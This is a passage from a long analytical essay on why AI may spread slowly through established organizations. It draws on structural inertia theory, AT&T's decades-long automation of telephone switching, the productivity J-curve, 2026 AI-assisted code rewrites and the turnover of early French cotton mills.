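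Laboratories also have bottlenecks. Amodei mentioned Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a task that can't be sped up limits how much faster the whole can go. If AI makes 80 percent of research work ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, research goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI made that 80 percent instantaneous, research would be only five times faster. The remaining fifth might include experiments that need scarce chips, or decisions that people insist on making themselves. Sarma and colleagues describe a view that such constraints could put a decade or more between AI that fully automates research and development and superintelligence. Few of these constraints have much to do with organizational inertia, which fits the AI Futures Project's view that inertia matters least in laboratories.

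### The facts in dispute

Sarma and colleagues warn that data on today's adoption may not settle the dispute about diffusion, because each side can explain the same figures and the crucial systems don't exist yet. Still, the two sides disagree on several things that evidence can address:

1. Whether established organizations can change their core features, such as their forms of authority and main technology, without putting their survival at risk.
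2. How long organizations needed to rebuild around earlier technologies, and how much of that time went on things that capable AI could do for them.
3. How fast new firms take work away from old ones, especially when a technology favors the newcomers.
4. How much work established firms have actually given to AI, and whether inertia or the failings of the models explains the rest.
5. Whether AI-native firms are obtaining the customers, licenses, capital and trust they need to replace incumbents, or mostly selling tools to them.
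6. Whether AI developers are speeding up their own research while other organizations lag, and whether governments can use the time that slow adoption leaves.
7. Whether slow adoption delays only the economic effects of AI, or also slows progress in capability by depriving developers of revenue and experience.

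## Whether established organizations can change their core

Organizational ecology gives a reason to think that rebuilding a claims department around AI would be dangerous for an old insurer, which could justify waiting. Hannan and Freeman favored selection over adaptation in 1977 on the premise that the pressures against changing an organization's structure were very strong. In *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984), they tried to explain this inertia and concluded that selection produces it, because surviving organizations tend to be hard to change.

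### Why dependable organizations resist change

Kelly and Amburgey (1991), in *Organizational Inertia and Momentum*, set out the 1984 argument before testing it. It starts from the premise that formal organizations perform more reliably than looser groups of people and can better account for what they did. Customers may value reliability more than efficiency. Eastern Airlines guaranteed a seat to every shuttle passenger who turned up, and in June 1961 it flew an extra plane for one passenger. The publicity more than repaid the cost. Accountability matters most where a service is risky. A hospital may care more about showing that a licensed doctor followed accepted procedure than about whether the patient recovered completely.

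An organization can be reliable and accountable only if it keeps working in much the same way. It achieves this by formalizing its goals and standardizing its routines, but these arrangements also give staff positions to protect and make the organization resist change. If dependable organizations fail less often, the survivors will mostly be those that resist change.

On this account, inertia can be something customers like, not simply bad management. An insurer's customers, for example, like that it pays the same kind of claim on the same terms every year.

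Hannan and Freeman also defined an organization as having high inertia when it reorganizes much more slowly than its environment changes, so the same organization can be nimble in one decade and inert in the next. An insurer that rebuilds its claims department in four years is quick by most standards. It is slow compared with AI progress, but that comparison exaggerates its problem because its survival depends on customers, rivals and regulators, which may change much more slowly than AI does.

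The theory is mainly about core features: an organization's stated goals, forms of authority, core technology and market strategy. Core technology includes the skills of the staff as well as the equipment. Other features are peripheral, and organizations can change them more easily. A merger with a similar company, for example, extends an organization's boundaries without altering what it basically is. The theory makes several predictions:

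- Organizations change core features less often than peripheral ones.
- Older organizations change their core less often, because they have had longer to formalize relationships and standardize routines.
- Larger organizations also change their core less often, because they rely more on formal roles and controls.
- Changing the core makes an organization more likely to fail. The danger is greater in complex organizations, where the links between units make a reorganization take longer.

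### Resetting the clock

The last of these predictions builds on what the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe described in 1965 as the liability of newness, the higher failure rate of young organizations. Hannan and Freeman reasoned that an old organization loses some of its advantage when it changes its core. Staff have to learn new roles, routines stop working, and customers may no longer know what to expect. The organization's risk of failure rises back toward that of a new one, which researchers call resetting the clock, then falls again if it survives.

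In a made-up example, a new insurer has a 10 percent chance of failing in its first year, and that chance falls by one percentage point each year. A long-established insurer has a steady 2 percent chance each year. If rebuilding its core made the established insurer as likely to fail as a new one, its chance of failing within five years would rise from about 10 percent to about 34 percent, so its managers would be sensible to refuse. But if rivals using AI raised an unchanged insurer's risk to 10 percent a year, its five-year risk would be about 41 percent, and rebuilding would be safer.

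William Barnett and Glenn Carroll's 1995 review of research on organizational change centers on the distinction between the process and content effects of a change. The *process* effect is the disruption of moving from one arrangement to another, and it is usually harmful. The *content* effect is the result of having the new arrangement, and it may be good or bad. If a study finds no overall effect on survival, the changes may have been harmless, or they may have been dangerous but had benefits that offset the danger.

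The liability of newness, the higher risk of failure among young organizations, also makes it harder for entrants to replace incumbents that won't change. Singh and Lumsden judged that most of the evidence supported it, with two complications. Weak organizations may die early, which would make the survivors look safer with age even if no individual organization became safer. Most new organizations are also small, and small organizations have more trouble raising capital, feel the burden of regulation more, and cannot offer staff the same long-term prospects. Among the airlines that Kelly and Amburgey studied, large ones failed significantly less often than small ones. Young airlines did not fail more often than old ones, although the earliest records were missing. If size is what protects a company, an entrant with a great deal of capital could avoid part of the problem.

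### Airlines after deregulation

Kelly and Amburgey studied 136 American airlines from 1962 to 1985 to find out whether a sudden change in the environment makes organizations change their core, and whether those that change it are more likely to fail. A federal board had controlled which airlines could enter or leave the industry and what they charged from 1938 until deregulation removed those controls in October 1978.

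The study measured changes in one core feature, market strategy. It recorded four kinds of change: going from carrying one kind of load to several, such as passengers, mail and heavy freight; going from several to one; diversifying into other businesses; and selling those businesses off. Once Kelly and Amburgey took each airline's past changes into account, they found that airlines were significantly *less* likely to diversify or to retreat from diversification after deregulation, and no more likely to alter the mix of what they carried. They had expected more of these changes. Sixty-two airlines failed during the study, and none of the four kinds of change had a significant effect on the risk of failure.

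Kelly and Amburgey presented both results as evidence against the theory, but the first is an odd counterexample. Most people would call it inertia if a company's whole environment changed and the company carried on as before. Kelly and Amburgey concluded that most airlines "did not respond with major adaptations".

However, the study is weak evidence that the airlines failed to adapt, because its measures could miss large changes. After deregulation, airlines introduced frequent-flyer programs, complicated fares and two-tier labor agreements, and replaced linear routes with hub networks. An airline that redrew its entire route map but kept carrying the same kinds of load counted as unchanged. The paper acknowledges this limitation, and suggests that airlines may have stopped diversifying because deregulation gave them better uses for their money within flying.

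The study is also weaker evidence about survival than it appears. It recorded only 89 changes across all the airlines, so it could easily have missed a moderate increase in risk. It also counted each airline's changes cumulatively. In 1980, the model therefore treated an airline that had diversified in 1965 the same as one that had diversified in 1979, although any disruption at the first would have been long over.

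Two other findings bear more on AI. The number of airlines founded and the number failing each year both rose sharply after deregulation, though the risk of failure for any one airline did not. So the industry was changing through selection, regardless of what its incumbents did. Airlines were also much more likely to make a change if they had made the same kind before, a pattern Kelly and Amburgey call momentum. Some of this pattern may only show that certain airlines were always prone to certain changes, but it suggests that a company's history affects which changes it can make as well as how many.

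### Newspapers and savings banks

Two years later Amburgey and Kelly, with William Barnett, published a test that did track the time since each change. *Resetting The Clock* (1993) covers 1,011 Finnish newspaper organizations over 193 years. The risk of failure rose immediately after a change and then declined, as the theory predicts. The chance of making another change of the same type also rose and then declined, so momentum faded too. The effects depended on how old a newspaper was when it changed.

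This is the strongest support for resetting the clock among these studies, and it may explain why the airline study found nothing. It also makes the prediction less discouraging for incumbents, because if the danger is temporary, a company with large reserves may survive it while a weaker one with the same plan fails.

Other studies found that the risk of failure depends on the kind of change. Kelly and Amburgey report early results from Heather Haveman's research on California savings and loan associations, which traditionally made home mortgage loans. Three kinds of core change raised the risk of failure and five had no detectable effect. In her published 1992 article, Haveman concluded that change could improve both performance and survival when it responded to a drastic shift in the environment and built on what the organization already knew how to do. Kelly and Amburgey also describe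 a study of voluntary organizations in which changing the sponsor or the area served increased the risk, while changing goals or structure did not.

Changing more did not always improve performance. *Governance Form and Organizational Adaptation*, a later study of American savings and loans in the 1980s, compared associations in mutual form with those in stock form. The mutuals were "in no sense inertial", but they were slightly less likely to move away from mortgage lending. They performed better overall, even though the decade's upheavals seemed to call for radical change.

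None of these researchers could assign changes at random, and it's hard to say which way this biases the results. Companies already in trouble may change their core as a last resort, which would make change look more dangerous than it is. Or it may be mainly healthy companies that have the resources to change, which would hide some of the danger.

Researchers tested the prediction about age in more settings, and Singh and Lumsden collect the early results:

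| Organizations | What happened as they got older |
|---|---|
| Voluntary social service organizations | Core changes became rarer and peripheral changes more common |
| Airlines | Three of the four kinds of core change became rarer |
| Business periodicals | The changes studied became rarer |
| Health maintenance organizations | Older ones took longer to convert from nonprofit to for-profit |
| Day care centers | Changes in strategy rose and fell twice |
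| Semiconductor companies | Strategy moved further from where it started |

The semiconductor result is a poor counterexample because a company that changed its strategy slightly every year would also end up further from its starting point as it aged, even if the changes were getting smaller. The day care centers are a real exception. The first result in the table also calls for caution, because it appeared only after the researchers adjusted for the time since each organization's last change. Without that adjustment, every kind of change became more common with age.

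The evidence supports the prediction about age fairly well, but not the one about size. Among the airlines, size significantly reduced only one of the four kinds of change, and only when the analysis included past changes. Some core changes endanger an organization for a while, but the evidence does not support the broad claim that changing the core greatly increases the risk of death.

A more basic weakness of the theory is that researchers disagree about what belongs to the core. Kelly and Amburgey list structure as a core feature in the study of voluntary organizations, while Singh and Lumsden, describing related research on such organizations, list it as peripheral. If researchers can decide after the fact that a harmless change must have been peripheral, the prediction becomes very hard to refute.

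### How inertia could build up

Hannan, Polos and Carroll later turned the theory into formal logic in *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change Revisited I* (2002). They consider cascading changes, where altering one part of an organization forces changes in others. They derive that a change raises the risk of failure more when it is more significant for the organization's structure and culture, and that the risk keeps growing the longer the reorganization lasts.

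Two years later, in *The evolution of inertia*, Hannan and colleagues derived that the typical level of inertia in a closed population of organizations rises over time, because selection favors organizations that resist changing their structure. Inertia rises faster when structures are more intricate and more opaque, meaning it is harder to see how a change in one place will affect another. A related paper, *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change Revisited III*, concludes that selection favors inertia more strongly when people are less able to foresee the consequences of a change.

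These are theorems derived from assumptions, not observations of real companies. They also depend heavily on the population being closed, since a steady supply of new firms could keep the average from rising. But the reasoning is plausible. When managers can't tell which reorganizations will work, many of those who try one will damage their company, and the companies that did nothing will be overrepresented among the survivors.

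### Missing a change in how the parts fit together

Structural inertia theory is mostly about organizations that would find it hard or dangerous to change. In *Architectural Innovation* (1990), Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark described companies that tried to keep up and failed because they misunderstood what had changed.

A product consists of components and an architecture, which is the way those components work together. Established companies are usually good at improving components. They have engineers for each one, and they know what to ask about it. Their knowledge of the architecture is less explicit. Once a design has settled, that knowledge is built into who talks to whom, which problems people watch for and what information they ignore. An architectural innovation changes how the components interact but leaves most of them alone. Much of what a company knows is then still useful,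 but some of it is misleading, and the company may not notice which parts are which.

Henderson and Clark studied makers of photolithographic aligners, machines that help transfer circuit patterns onto semiconductor wafers. The industry went through several architectural innovations, and the leading company repeatedly lost its lead in the next generation of machines, often after investing heavily in it. Kasper Instruments, an early leader that left the industry in 1981, made aligners that held a patterned mask against the wafer. The next generation kept a tiny gap between mask and wafer. Kasper offered a version with a gap but did not understand how much more precisely the parts had to work together. When customers complained, Kasper blamed their processing mistakes. Its engineers examined Canon's successful machine and dismissed it as a copy of their own.

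This is one industry with unusually demanding engineering, and its companies were redesigning a product, not their own offices. But the mechanism applies easily to office work. The old insurer could add an excellent AI system to each step of a claim without changing the order of the steps or the queues between them. Every department would report that it was using AI successfully, while customers waited almost as long as before.

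### Is AI a change to the core?

AI can be a core or a peripheral change, depending on how an organization uses it, and the theory makes opposite predictions for the two cases.

If the old insurer gives its claims handlers chatbots to draft letters and summarize files, it changes very little about its core. The same people still decide claims for the same customers and report to the same managers. The theory predicts that established companies will make this kind of change readily and at little risk, and the study of voluntary organizations suggests that age may even help. So rapid growth in this kind of use would not be evidence against structural inertia.

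Having AI decide the claims, by contrast, changes the insurer's core technology, a large part of which was the handlers' skill. It also changes the forms of authority, because somebody has to decide how much money the system can pay out without approval and who answers for its mistakes. If the insurer then starts selling policies on the promise of instant payment, its market strategy changes too. The theory predicts that incumbents will rarely make such changes, that old ones will be especially slow, and that some of those that try will be worse off for several years.

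The airline study measured only market strategy, and Kelly and Amburgey said the field still needed research on goals, authority and technology. Authority and technology are the core features that AI seems most likely to disturb, so applying the theory to AI means extending it beyond its best-tested cases.

Patel's AI worker, which takes over an existing job and learns it as a new employee would, is the hardest case to classify. To Henderson and Clark, this would look like replacing a component, because the links between jobs stay the same, and incumbents usually manage that kind of change well. In structural inertia theory, however, replacing the skills of most of the staff changes the core technology, even if the organization chart stays the same. I expect whether the core changes to depend more on accountability than on the chart. If a regulator, a court and an angry customer all accept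 the AI's records as they accepted a human handler's, the insurer can keep most of its structure. Otherwise, both the insurer and any newcomer have to work out a new chain of responsibility.

Capable AI could also make core changes less dangerous. In the formal theory, risk grows with the length of a reorganization, and an AI system that did much of the reorganizing could shorten it considerably. It might also make the organization less opaque by tracing which other departments a proposed change would affect. So someone who accepts structural inertia theory can still expect AI to weaken inertia.

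Limited foresight, however, is a reason for a company not to change its core. A company that designs its departments around today's models does not know what next year's models will do or cost. It may spend three years building checks for errors that the models stop making after the first year. Under these conditions, the theory favors companies that leave their core alone, at least until competition makes that riskier than changing it.

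Kelly and Amburgey suggest that a series of small changes may be more feasible than one big change. An insurer could let AI settle broken windows, then minor leaks, then larger claims, and the momentum from each step would make the next more likely. Adoption would look slow for years and then speed up, mostly at companies that had started early. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, the introduction to a journal's special issue, describes research by Pontikes and Barnett that also supports starting early. Organizations that moved quickly into an area of knowledge after others had shown its value gained less from it in the market than those consistently committed to it. The weakness of small steps, which Henderson and Clark identified, is that a company can improve every part of its process without ever redesigning the whole.

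An incumbent could also found a separate company that uses AI from the start. This leaves the parent's core unchanged and gives the new company capital and a familiar name, though its staff would still have to learn to work together.

If most incumbents can't change their core, AI will have to spread through selection, which may also be slow. The same introduction describes models in which competition among organizations takes a very long time to settle, and in which a weaker strategy can survive indefinitely if it gained a large enough foothold early. It also describes Barnett's finding that large organizations can be weak competitors yet unlikely to fail, because institutional advantages protect them. An insurer with two thousand claims handlers, a well-known name and a century of dealings with regulators might be one of these.

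## How long it takes to rebuild an organization around a new technology

Structural inertia theory suggests why an organization might avoid changing its core, but not how long such a change takes. Evidence on that has to come from firms that completed one. The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), which ran the Bell System of regional telephone companies, took about 90 years to adopt a machine that did one job. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, used company archives, newspapers and census records to find out why.

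### The telephone switchboard

Early telephone users told an operator whom they wanted to reach, and she connected them by plugging a wire into a switchboard, which was called switching. Almon Strowger invented a mechanical switch in 1889, but in the 1920s operators still made up more than half the workforce of AT&T, by then the largest employer in the United States.

AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. It replaced its last local operators, on California's Santa Catalina Island, in June 1978.

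The 90 years include several kinds of waiting. When AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s, it found no real savings and no better service, because operators were already fast and accurate. The machines needed until about 1917 to match them on speed and errors. AT&T then began advising its regional companies to automate in large cities, where its engineers expected to need 70 to 80 percent fewer operators. By 1930, 32 percent of Bell telephones had automatic service, and by 1940, 60 percent did. If the deployment lag began when the machine could do the job well, it took about two decades to reach half of Bell's telephones. (This is a little generous to AT&T, which made its own equipment and could have tried harder to improve it.)

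Two decades is still a long time for a company with few of the usual reasons for delay. AT&T had plenty of capital, a powerful head office, its own equipment factory and years of test results.

Feigenbaum and Gross attribute part of the delay to how much of the telephone system depended on operators. Operators timed calls, wrote billing tickets, looked up numbers, and helped callers who had trouble dialing or an emergency. AT&T had designed its telephones, directories and prices around them. To replace the operators, it had to rewire exchanges and sometimes put up new buildings, issue new telephones and directories, hire temporary operators for the months before the switch, and teach the public to dial, partly through short films at the cinema. Callers in big cities were used to asking for an exchange by name and then giving four digits, but a dial had only digits, so AT&T printed letters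 beside them to let people dial the start of the exchange's name.

### Why automating one task can raise costs

Feigenbaum and Gross call switching an "integral task" because it interacted with nearly everything else the company did. In their model, a firm carries out several activities. Each has its own task, and all of them also use the integral task. The cost of an activity is

1 − (α/2 × the number of its two tasks that are automated) − β if both tasks use the same method.

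Here α is the savings from machines, and β is the benefit of the two tasks fitting together, whether people do both or machines do both.

Suppose α is 0.20 and β is 0.15. When people do every task, each activity costs 0.85. If the firm automates only the integral task, it saves 0.10 but loses the 0.15 benefit of fit, so the cost rises to 0.90. If it automates everything, the cost falls to 0.65. Automating only the integral task would therefore be a mistake even if the machine were free, and this is true whenever β is greater than α/2. Automating everything requires a separate investment for each task, so a firm with ten activities needs eleven investments and should wait if the savings don't cover them.

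The model explains how sensible managers could wait for decades, but nobody has measured β at AT&T. Feigenbaum and Gross looked instead for signs that automation changed the rest of the firm. They compared telephone workforces in 2,846 towns and cities, 261 of which got dial service before the 1940 census. They report that the number of operators fell by nearly 50 percent after a town got dial service, although the logarithmic estimate in their table converts to about 36 percent. The remaining operators were older. Telephone companies employed more clerks, mechanics, electrical engineers and managers, but fewer electricians.

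These figures show that reorganization came with automation. They are weaker evidence that the need to reorganize caused the delay, since any company that installs complicated machines will probably hire more engineers. The archives are more convincing because they describe problems, such as the numbering system, that AT&T had to solve before it could automate.

### The small exchanges

After Norfolk, AT&T took another 59 years to finish automating its exchanges. Feigenbaum and Gross think this was mainly because automation didn't pay in small places. The need to reorganize doesn't explain the delay, because AT&T was already developing a standard procedure for converting an exchange by the time of the Norfolk conversion.

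A town with 1,000 telephones has about 500,000 possible connections, while a city with 10,000 has about 50 million. Manual switching therefore became much more expensive as a network grew, so a machine saved far more in a city than in a village. By 1940, 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in the sample had at least some automatic service, compared with 31 percent of cities ranked 101 to 500 and 7 percent of the rest. More than two fifths of Americans still lived in rural areas.

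So inertia may not explain why a village still had an operator in 1950. This part of the delay may also be a poor guide to AI, because a small firm can rent the same model as a large one and pay only for what it uses, although it still bears the cost of reorganizing.

### Did monopoly cause the delay?

AT&T faced competition while it was testing automatic switches. Its original patents expired in 1894, and thousands of independent telephone companies entered the business. A few adopted Strowger's system, and by 1904 AT&T's engineers were studying independent exchanges in Chicago, Dayton and other cities. Some newer companies were using automatic switches at least 15 years before AT&T did.

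Most of the independents apparently also started with operators, even though they had no existing system to protect. This suggests that the early machines weren't good enough for most purposes, so what looks like inertia at the old company may have had another cause. The independents also complicate the argument about small markets, since they adopted automatic switches especially in small rural exchanges, where it was hard to staff a switchboard day and night. A machine that works all night can be worth buying even if it handles few calls, and a model based on the number of possible connections leaves out this benefit.

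The early adopters of automatic switching did not displace AT&T, whose share of American telephones rose from 51 percent in 1907 to 79 percent in 1932. AT&T bought many independents and refused to connect its customers to the others. Better switches were little use to subscribers who couldn't call people on AT&T's network. AT&T also learned about automatic switching from the companies it bought.

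In 1913 a settlement with the Justice Department effectively made AT&T a regulated monopoly. Feigenbaum and Gross doubt that this slowed automation much. Regulators limited AT&T's return on its capital, which gave the company a reason to invest in expensive equipment and then ask for higher prices. They also note that Britain took from 1912 to 1976 to automate its telephone network, and Australia from 1912 to 1991. But state-owned postal organizations ran both networks, so the comparison is better evidence about American regulation than about monopoly.

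They admit the effect of weak competition is hard to determine. Competition might have pushed AT&T to automate sooner, or it might have divided the market so that each company had too few customers to justify the machines. Monopoly probably explains little of the delay before 1917, when AT&T had rivals and the machines were worse. It could explain more of the later delay, because a regional Bell company that automated late was unlikely to lose customers to a competitor.

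### Electric motors and the productivity J-curve

In a 1990 article on the dynamo and the computer, the economic historian Paul David explained why factories were slow to benefit from electricity. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. An owner who replaced the engine with a large electric motor kept the same shafts and layout, and gained little. The bigger gains came from giving each machine its own motor, which let owners arrange machines in the order of the work but often meant redesigning the whole factory.

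This helps explain why manufacturing productivity took decades to respond. But some of the delay was thrift. Owners with sound buildings and working steam engines had good reason to keep using them until they wore out.

Official statistics can make this kind of delay look longer than it is. When a firm reorganizes, it invests in things that statisticians mostly don't count, such as new procedures and trained staff. Its measured productivity falls at first because people are doing this work instead of producing goods or services. It rises later, as the new procedures and training start to increase output. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve.

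Suppose an insurer has 100 claims handlers who each settle one batch of claims a year. For three years, ten of them work on redesigning the department:

| | Before | Years 1 to 3 | Year 4 onward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handlers settling claims | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Batches settled per year | 100 | 90 | 115 |
| Redesign work, valued in batches | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Measured output per handler | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.15 |

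During the redesign, the insurer looks 10 percent less productive, even though its total output, including the new procedures, is still worth 100 batches. In year 4 its measured productivity jumps by 28 percent. This jump overstates the improvement, because part of the gain is a return on the 30 batches' worth of work the insurer invested earlier. If a normal return plus wear and tear comes to 20 percent of that investment a year, that 20 percent accounts for 6 of the 15 extra batches.

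Poor productivity figures are therefore compatible both with AI being useless and with AI being about to raise productivity. To tell which is true, we would have to check whether firms are spending time and money on reorganizing, since an insurer that has only bought chatbot subscriptions isn't making the investment that causes the initial dip in a J-curve.

### Technologies that spread quickly

Not every important technology needs reorganization. Feigenbaum and Gross mention hybrid seed corn, which farmers adopted quickly wherever it suited local conditions, without dramatically changing how they farmed. Vaccines and antibiotics also spread rapidly in the mid-twentieth century. They had enormous effects on public health and required no significant changes in medical practice.

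The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb make a related distinction between point solutions and system solutions in AI. A point solution, such as software that flags suspicious card payments, fits into an existing process. A system solution works only if the organization redesigns the process around it. Their example is an online shop that ships goods before customers order them, which would require a new way of handling returns, among many other changes.

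The same AI model can be a point solution at the old insurer if it summarizes files for the handlers, or a system solution if it decides the claims. Coding assistants are mostly point solutions in firms that already test and review their code. The sepsis model's history suggests that hospital alerts, which look like point solutions, are often system solutions because somebody has to decide who responds to them.

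AI should spread more slowly in tasks that affect many other activities. Translation, transcription and literature searches affect few, so AI should spread quickly there, while AI that manages a hospital ward or approves mortgages should take much longer. An important use of AI can still be easy to adopt. An AI-designed drug could save millions of lives and be as easy for a doctor to prescribe as any other pill, even if developing it required a drug company to reorganize completely.

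### When AI does the reorganizing

The history of these technologies may mislead us about AI because a capable AI, unlike an electric motor, could do some of the work of reorganizing the firm that adopts it.

It might also make some of that work unnecessary. AT&T needed dials, new numbers and a public education campaign because its machine could do only a small part of an operator's job. An AI operator could have answered the caller by voice, looked up the number, connected the call and written the billing ticket. In the model, this corresponds to a lower β. If AI can work with people the way other people do, a firm loses little by automating one task at a time. AT&T would still have had to dismiss its operators, persuade skeptical managers and deal with Congress, but customers might have noticed little change.

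For the changes that remain necessary, the best evidence that AI can speed them up comes from software.

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used AI to rewrite Bun, a widely used program that runs JavaScript code. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many kinds of memory error. The work took 11 days and cost about $165,000 in computing at list prices. Up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude worked at once, some writing code and others checking it for mistakes. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year, and says his team would never have spent that long on it.

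GitHub's rewrite of the software that runs its Copilot coding agent was slower but a more typical company project. It produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) puts the cost at around $120,000 for AI plus roughly three weeks of the lead engineer's time. The lead engineer, Stephen Toub, estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) says that a rewrite of this size was not affordable before AI agents.

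GitHub advertised the migration of its Copilot runtime to Rust as the work of one engineer, Toub, and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, considers this true only in a narrow sense, since Toub's colleagues reviewed the work and built the parts that connect the runtime to other software. GitHub replaced one component at a time and kept releasing new versions throughout.

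Both estimates of the time saved come from people whose employers sell AI coding tools. If they are right, AI made the Bun rewrite about 33 times faster and GitHub's about four to seven times faster.

### What the rewrites leave out

Rewriting a program is an unusually good task for AI because the old program shows what the new one should do. Bun also had automated tests that made more than a million checks and worked regardless of the language Bun was written in. Sumner could tell the agents to keep going until every test passed. He still found 19 new bugs afterward, which his team fixed. An insurer has nothing comparable for its claims department. Its old software records which claims the insurer paid, but not necessarily why, and some of those decisions were wrong.

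AI can write new software too. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes three engineers using the company's Codex agent to produce about a million lines in five months, starting with no human-written code. The engineers were free to decide what the software should do, whereas the insurer's staff would have to agree on that with lawyers, regulators and one another.

Code can also be finished before people are ready to rely on it. Sumner merged the new version into Bun's main code on May 14. Anthropic, which had bought Bun in December 2025, began using it in Claude Code in June, and Willison (2026), in *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, confirmed this by inspecting his own copy. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, noted that there was still no regular stable release on July 27, more than ten weeks after the merge, although Bun had usually released one every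 month. Over 18 days that July, the number of automated code changes waiting for a decision rose from 1,277 to 2,475. Anyone could use a test version, so the delay may reflect caution rather than serious trouble, but writing the code was no longer the slow part.

Sumner, who created Bun, also had the authority to approve the code himself. He decided that the tests were good enough and merged it. No manager lost a department, and users didn't have to learn anything new.

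The changes that AT&T made give a sense of what these projects do and don't tell us about the old insurer:

| Change at AT&T | Similar change at the insurer | Evidence from the rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Make automatic and manual equipment work together | Connect old databases to the AI system | Strong where good tests exist |
| Write procedures for converting an exchange | Write new claims procedures | Some, since AI can draft and check them |
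| Train staff and teach customers to dial | Train staff and explain automated decisions to customers | Little |
| Persuade local managers | Persuade the claims director | None |
| Get new prices approved | Get automated refusals approved | None |

Suppose the insurer's four-year rebuild consists of two years of software and database work, then two years of everything else. If AI speeds up the software work as much as it did for Bun, the rebuild still takes just over two years. At GitHub's rate, it takes 27 to 31 months. Either would be a large improvement, but further progress in coding would hardly shorten the rebuild.

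AI could also shorten the remaining two years in other ways, for example by simulating a new claims process on old files or training each handler individually. Cheap software also makes mistakes less expensive. A firm that can rebuild its systems in a few months doesn't need to predict what AI will look like in five years, because it can rebuild them again. This weakens one of the better arguments for leaving core systems alone.

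Some organizations may wait because they expect AI to make the job easier. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* responds to a Microsoft job advertisement that set a goal of one engineer rewriting a million lines of code in a month. It says the idea that a few engineers with AI can modernize a multimillion-line system in months is dangerously naive, and warns that many board members in government and finance would love to believe it. The Bun and GitHub projects make the idea look much less naive for well-tested software. Old government and banking systems may be harder to modernize, especially if nobody fully understands what they do.

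Waiting can be rational for a while. Suppose replacing a system costs $10 million today and the price halves each year. By waiting a year, a firm saves $5 million on the replacement. If the new system would have saved it $3 million that year, the firm still comes out $2 million ahead. Waiting a second year would save only $2.5 million and forgo another $3 million, so the firm should replace the system after the first year.

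## How fast new firms replace old ones

A firm that waits for the price to fall before reorganizing risks losing customers to competitors in the meantime. The length of the deployment lag depends partly on whether competitors take those customers, so it matters how quickly new firms have displaced old ones in the past.

### The mills that disappeared

Until the late eighteenth century, women spun cotton at home, one thread at a time. British inventors then developed machines that spun many threads at once. The machines usually ran on water power and the workers needed close supervision, so spinning moved into mills. *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth* (Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2020) examines what happened next in France, using a government survey of 340 mills in 1806 and a census of 528 mills from around 1840.

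Every mill in the data had already adopted the machines, so the study measures what happened after adoption. Output per worker rose by 82 percent between the two dates. Juhász and colleagues compared this with two industries that were also getting new equipment, but had worked in plants for centuries and could fit it into their existing buildings. Output per worker rose by 68 percent in metallurgy and 33 percent in paper milling. (All three figures are differences in logarithms. They convert to ordinary increases of about 127, 97 and 39 percent.)

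The industries differed more in which plants the improvement came from. In metallurgy and paper milling, productivity rose across the whole range of plants. In cotton, the best mills of 1840 were only modestly more productive than the best mills of 1806, but the worst mills had gone. A cotton mill at the 90th percentile produced 8.7 times as much per worker as one at the 10th percentile in 1806, and 3.2 times as much in 1840.

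Very few of the inefficient mills had improved. Only 5 percent of the cotton mills in the 1806 survey were still operating in 1840, and more efficient entrants had replaced the rest. Survival was 38 percent in metallurgy, and 12 percent in paper milling over a longer period. The study matched plants partly by the owner's name, so some cotton mills that appear to have closed may only have changed owners. But of the places that had a single cotton mill in 1806, only 13 percent still had any cotton mill in 1840.

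If mills closed at a constant rate, 5 percent survival over 34 years means that about 8 percent closed each year and half were gone within eight years. So individual mills were fairly short-lived, but the industry took much longer to settle on a good way of running one. The historian Sidney Pollard, whom Juhász and colleagues cite, judged that British mills had more or less standardized their layout by 1830, about six decades after the first of the new spinning machines. France probably took decades too, though data from only two dates can't show how much of the gain came early.

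### Why it paid to come later

Cotton mills passed material continuously through a long series of machines, which no other industry had done on that scale. Owners had to work out where to put each machine and how to carry power to every floor, let in enough daylight, and keep vibration from shaking the walls apart. They also had to decide how to pay workers. Merchants had paid home spinners by the piece, but piece rates made little sense in a mill, where speed depended on the whole production line. By one estimate, British employers took two generations to develop efficient ways of managing mill workers.

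A mistake in one of these choices could reduce the benefit of getting the others right. Suppose a mill's productivity is the product of its scores for layout, power supply and management. A mill that scores 0.9 on all three has a productivity of 0.73. If its layout scores only 0.3, its productivity is 0.24, even though the other two scores are still 0.9. Juhász and colleagues use a model with this kind of interaction to explain why so many early mills did badly.

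Layout mistakes were especially costly because an owner couldn't cheaply move the walls. In a sample of 58 mills with known founding dates, those built before 1820 had up to seven floors and ranged from long and narrow to square. Later mills mostly had about three floors and were roughly twice as long as wide.

When the mills operating in 1806 are split in half by age, at three years old, the younger half were 58 percent more productive. The older mills should have been ahead if the main difficulty had been learning to operate the machines. The gap was about as large after Juhász and colleagues accounted for the number of workers, the amount of machinery per worker and the type of machine. By 1840 young mills had no advantage. Mills near a highly productive one also did better in 1806, and this pattern had mostly faded by 1840, as one would expect if owners had been copying their neighbors.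 The age pattern is hard to explain unless the need to reorganize caused the closures, though a comparison of three industries cannot prove that it did.

The mills that failed were new firms, not old ones resisting a new technology, and most of the founders whose backgrounds are known came from trade and banking. The study therefore shows an additional delay, in which the first firms built around a technology get the organization wrong and other new firms have to replace them. It doesn't show how long mills took to displace home spinners. The first AI-native insurers could fail in the same way even if the idea behind them is right. Juhász and colleagues also point out that if latecomers can copy whatever works, each firm has a reason to let others go first.

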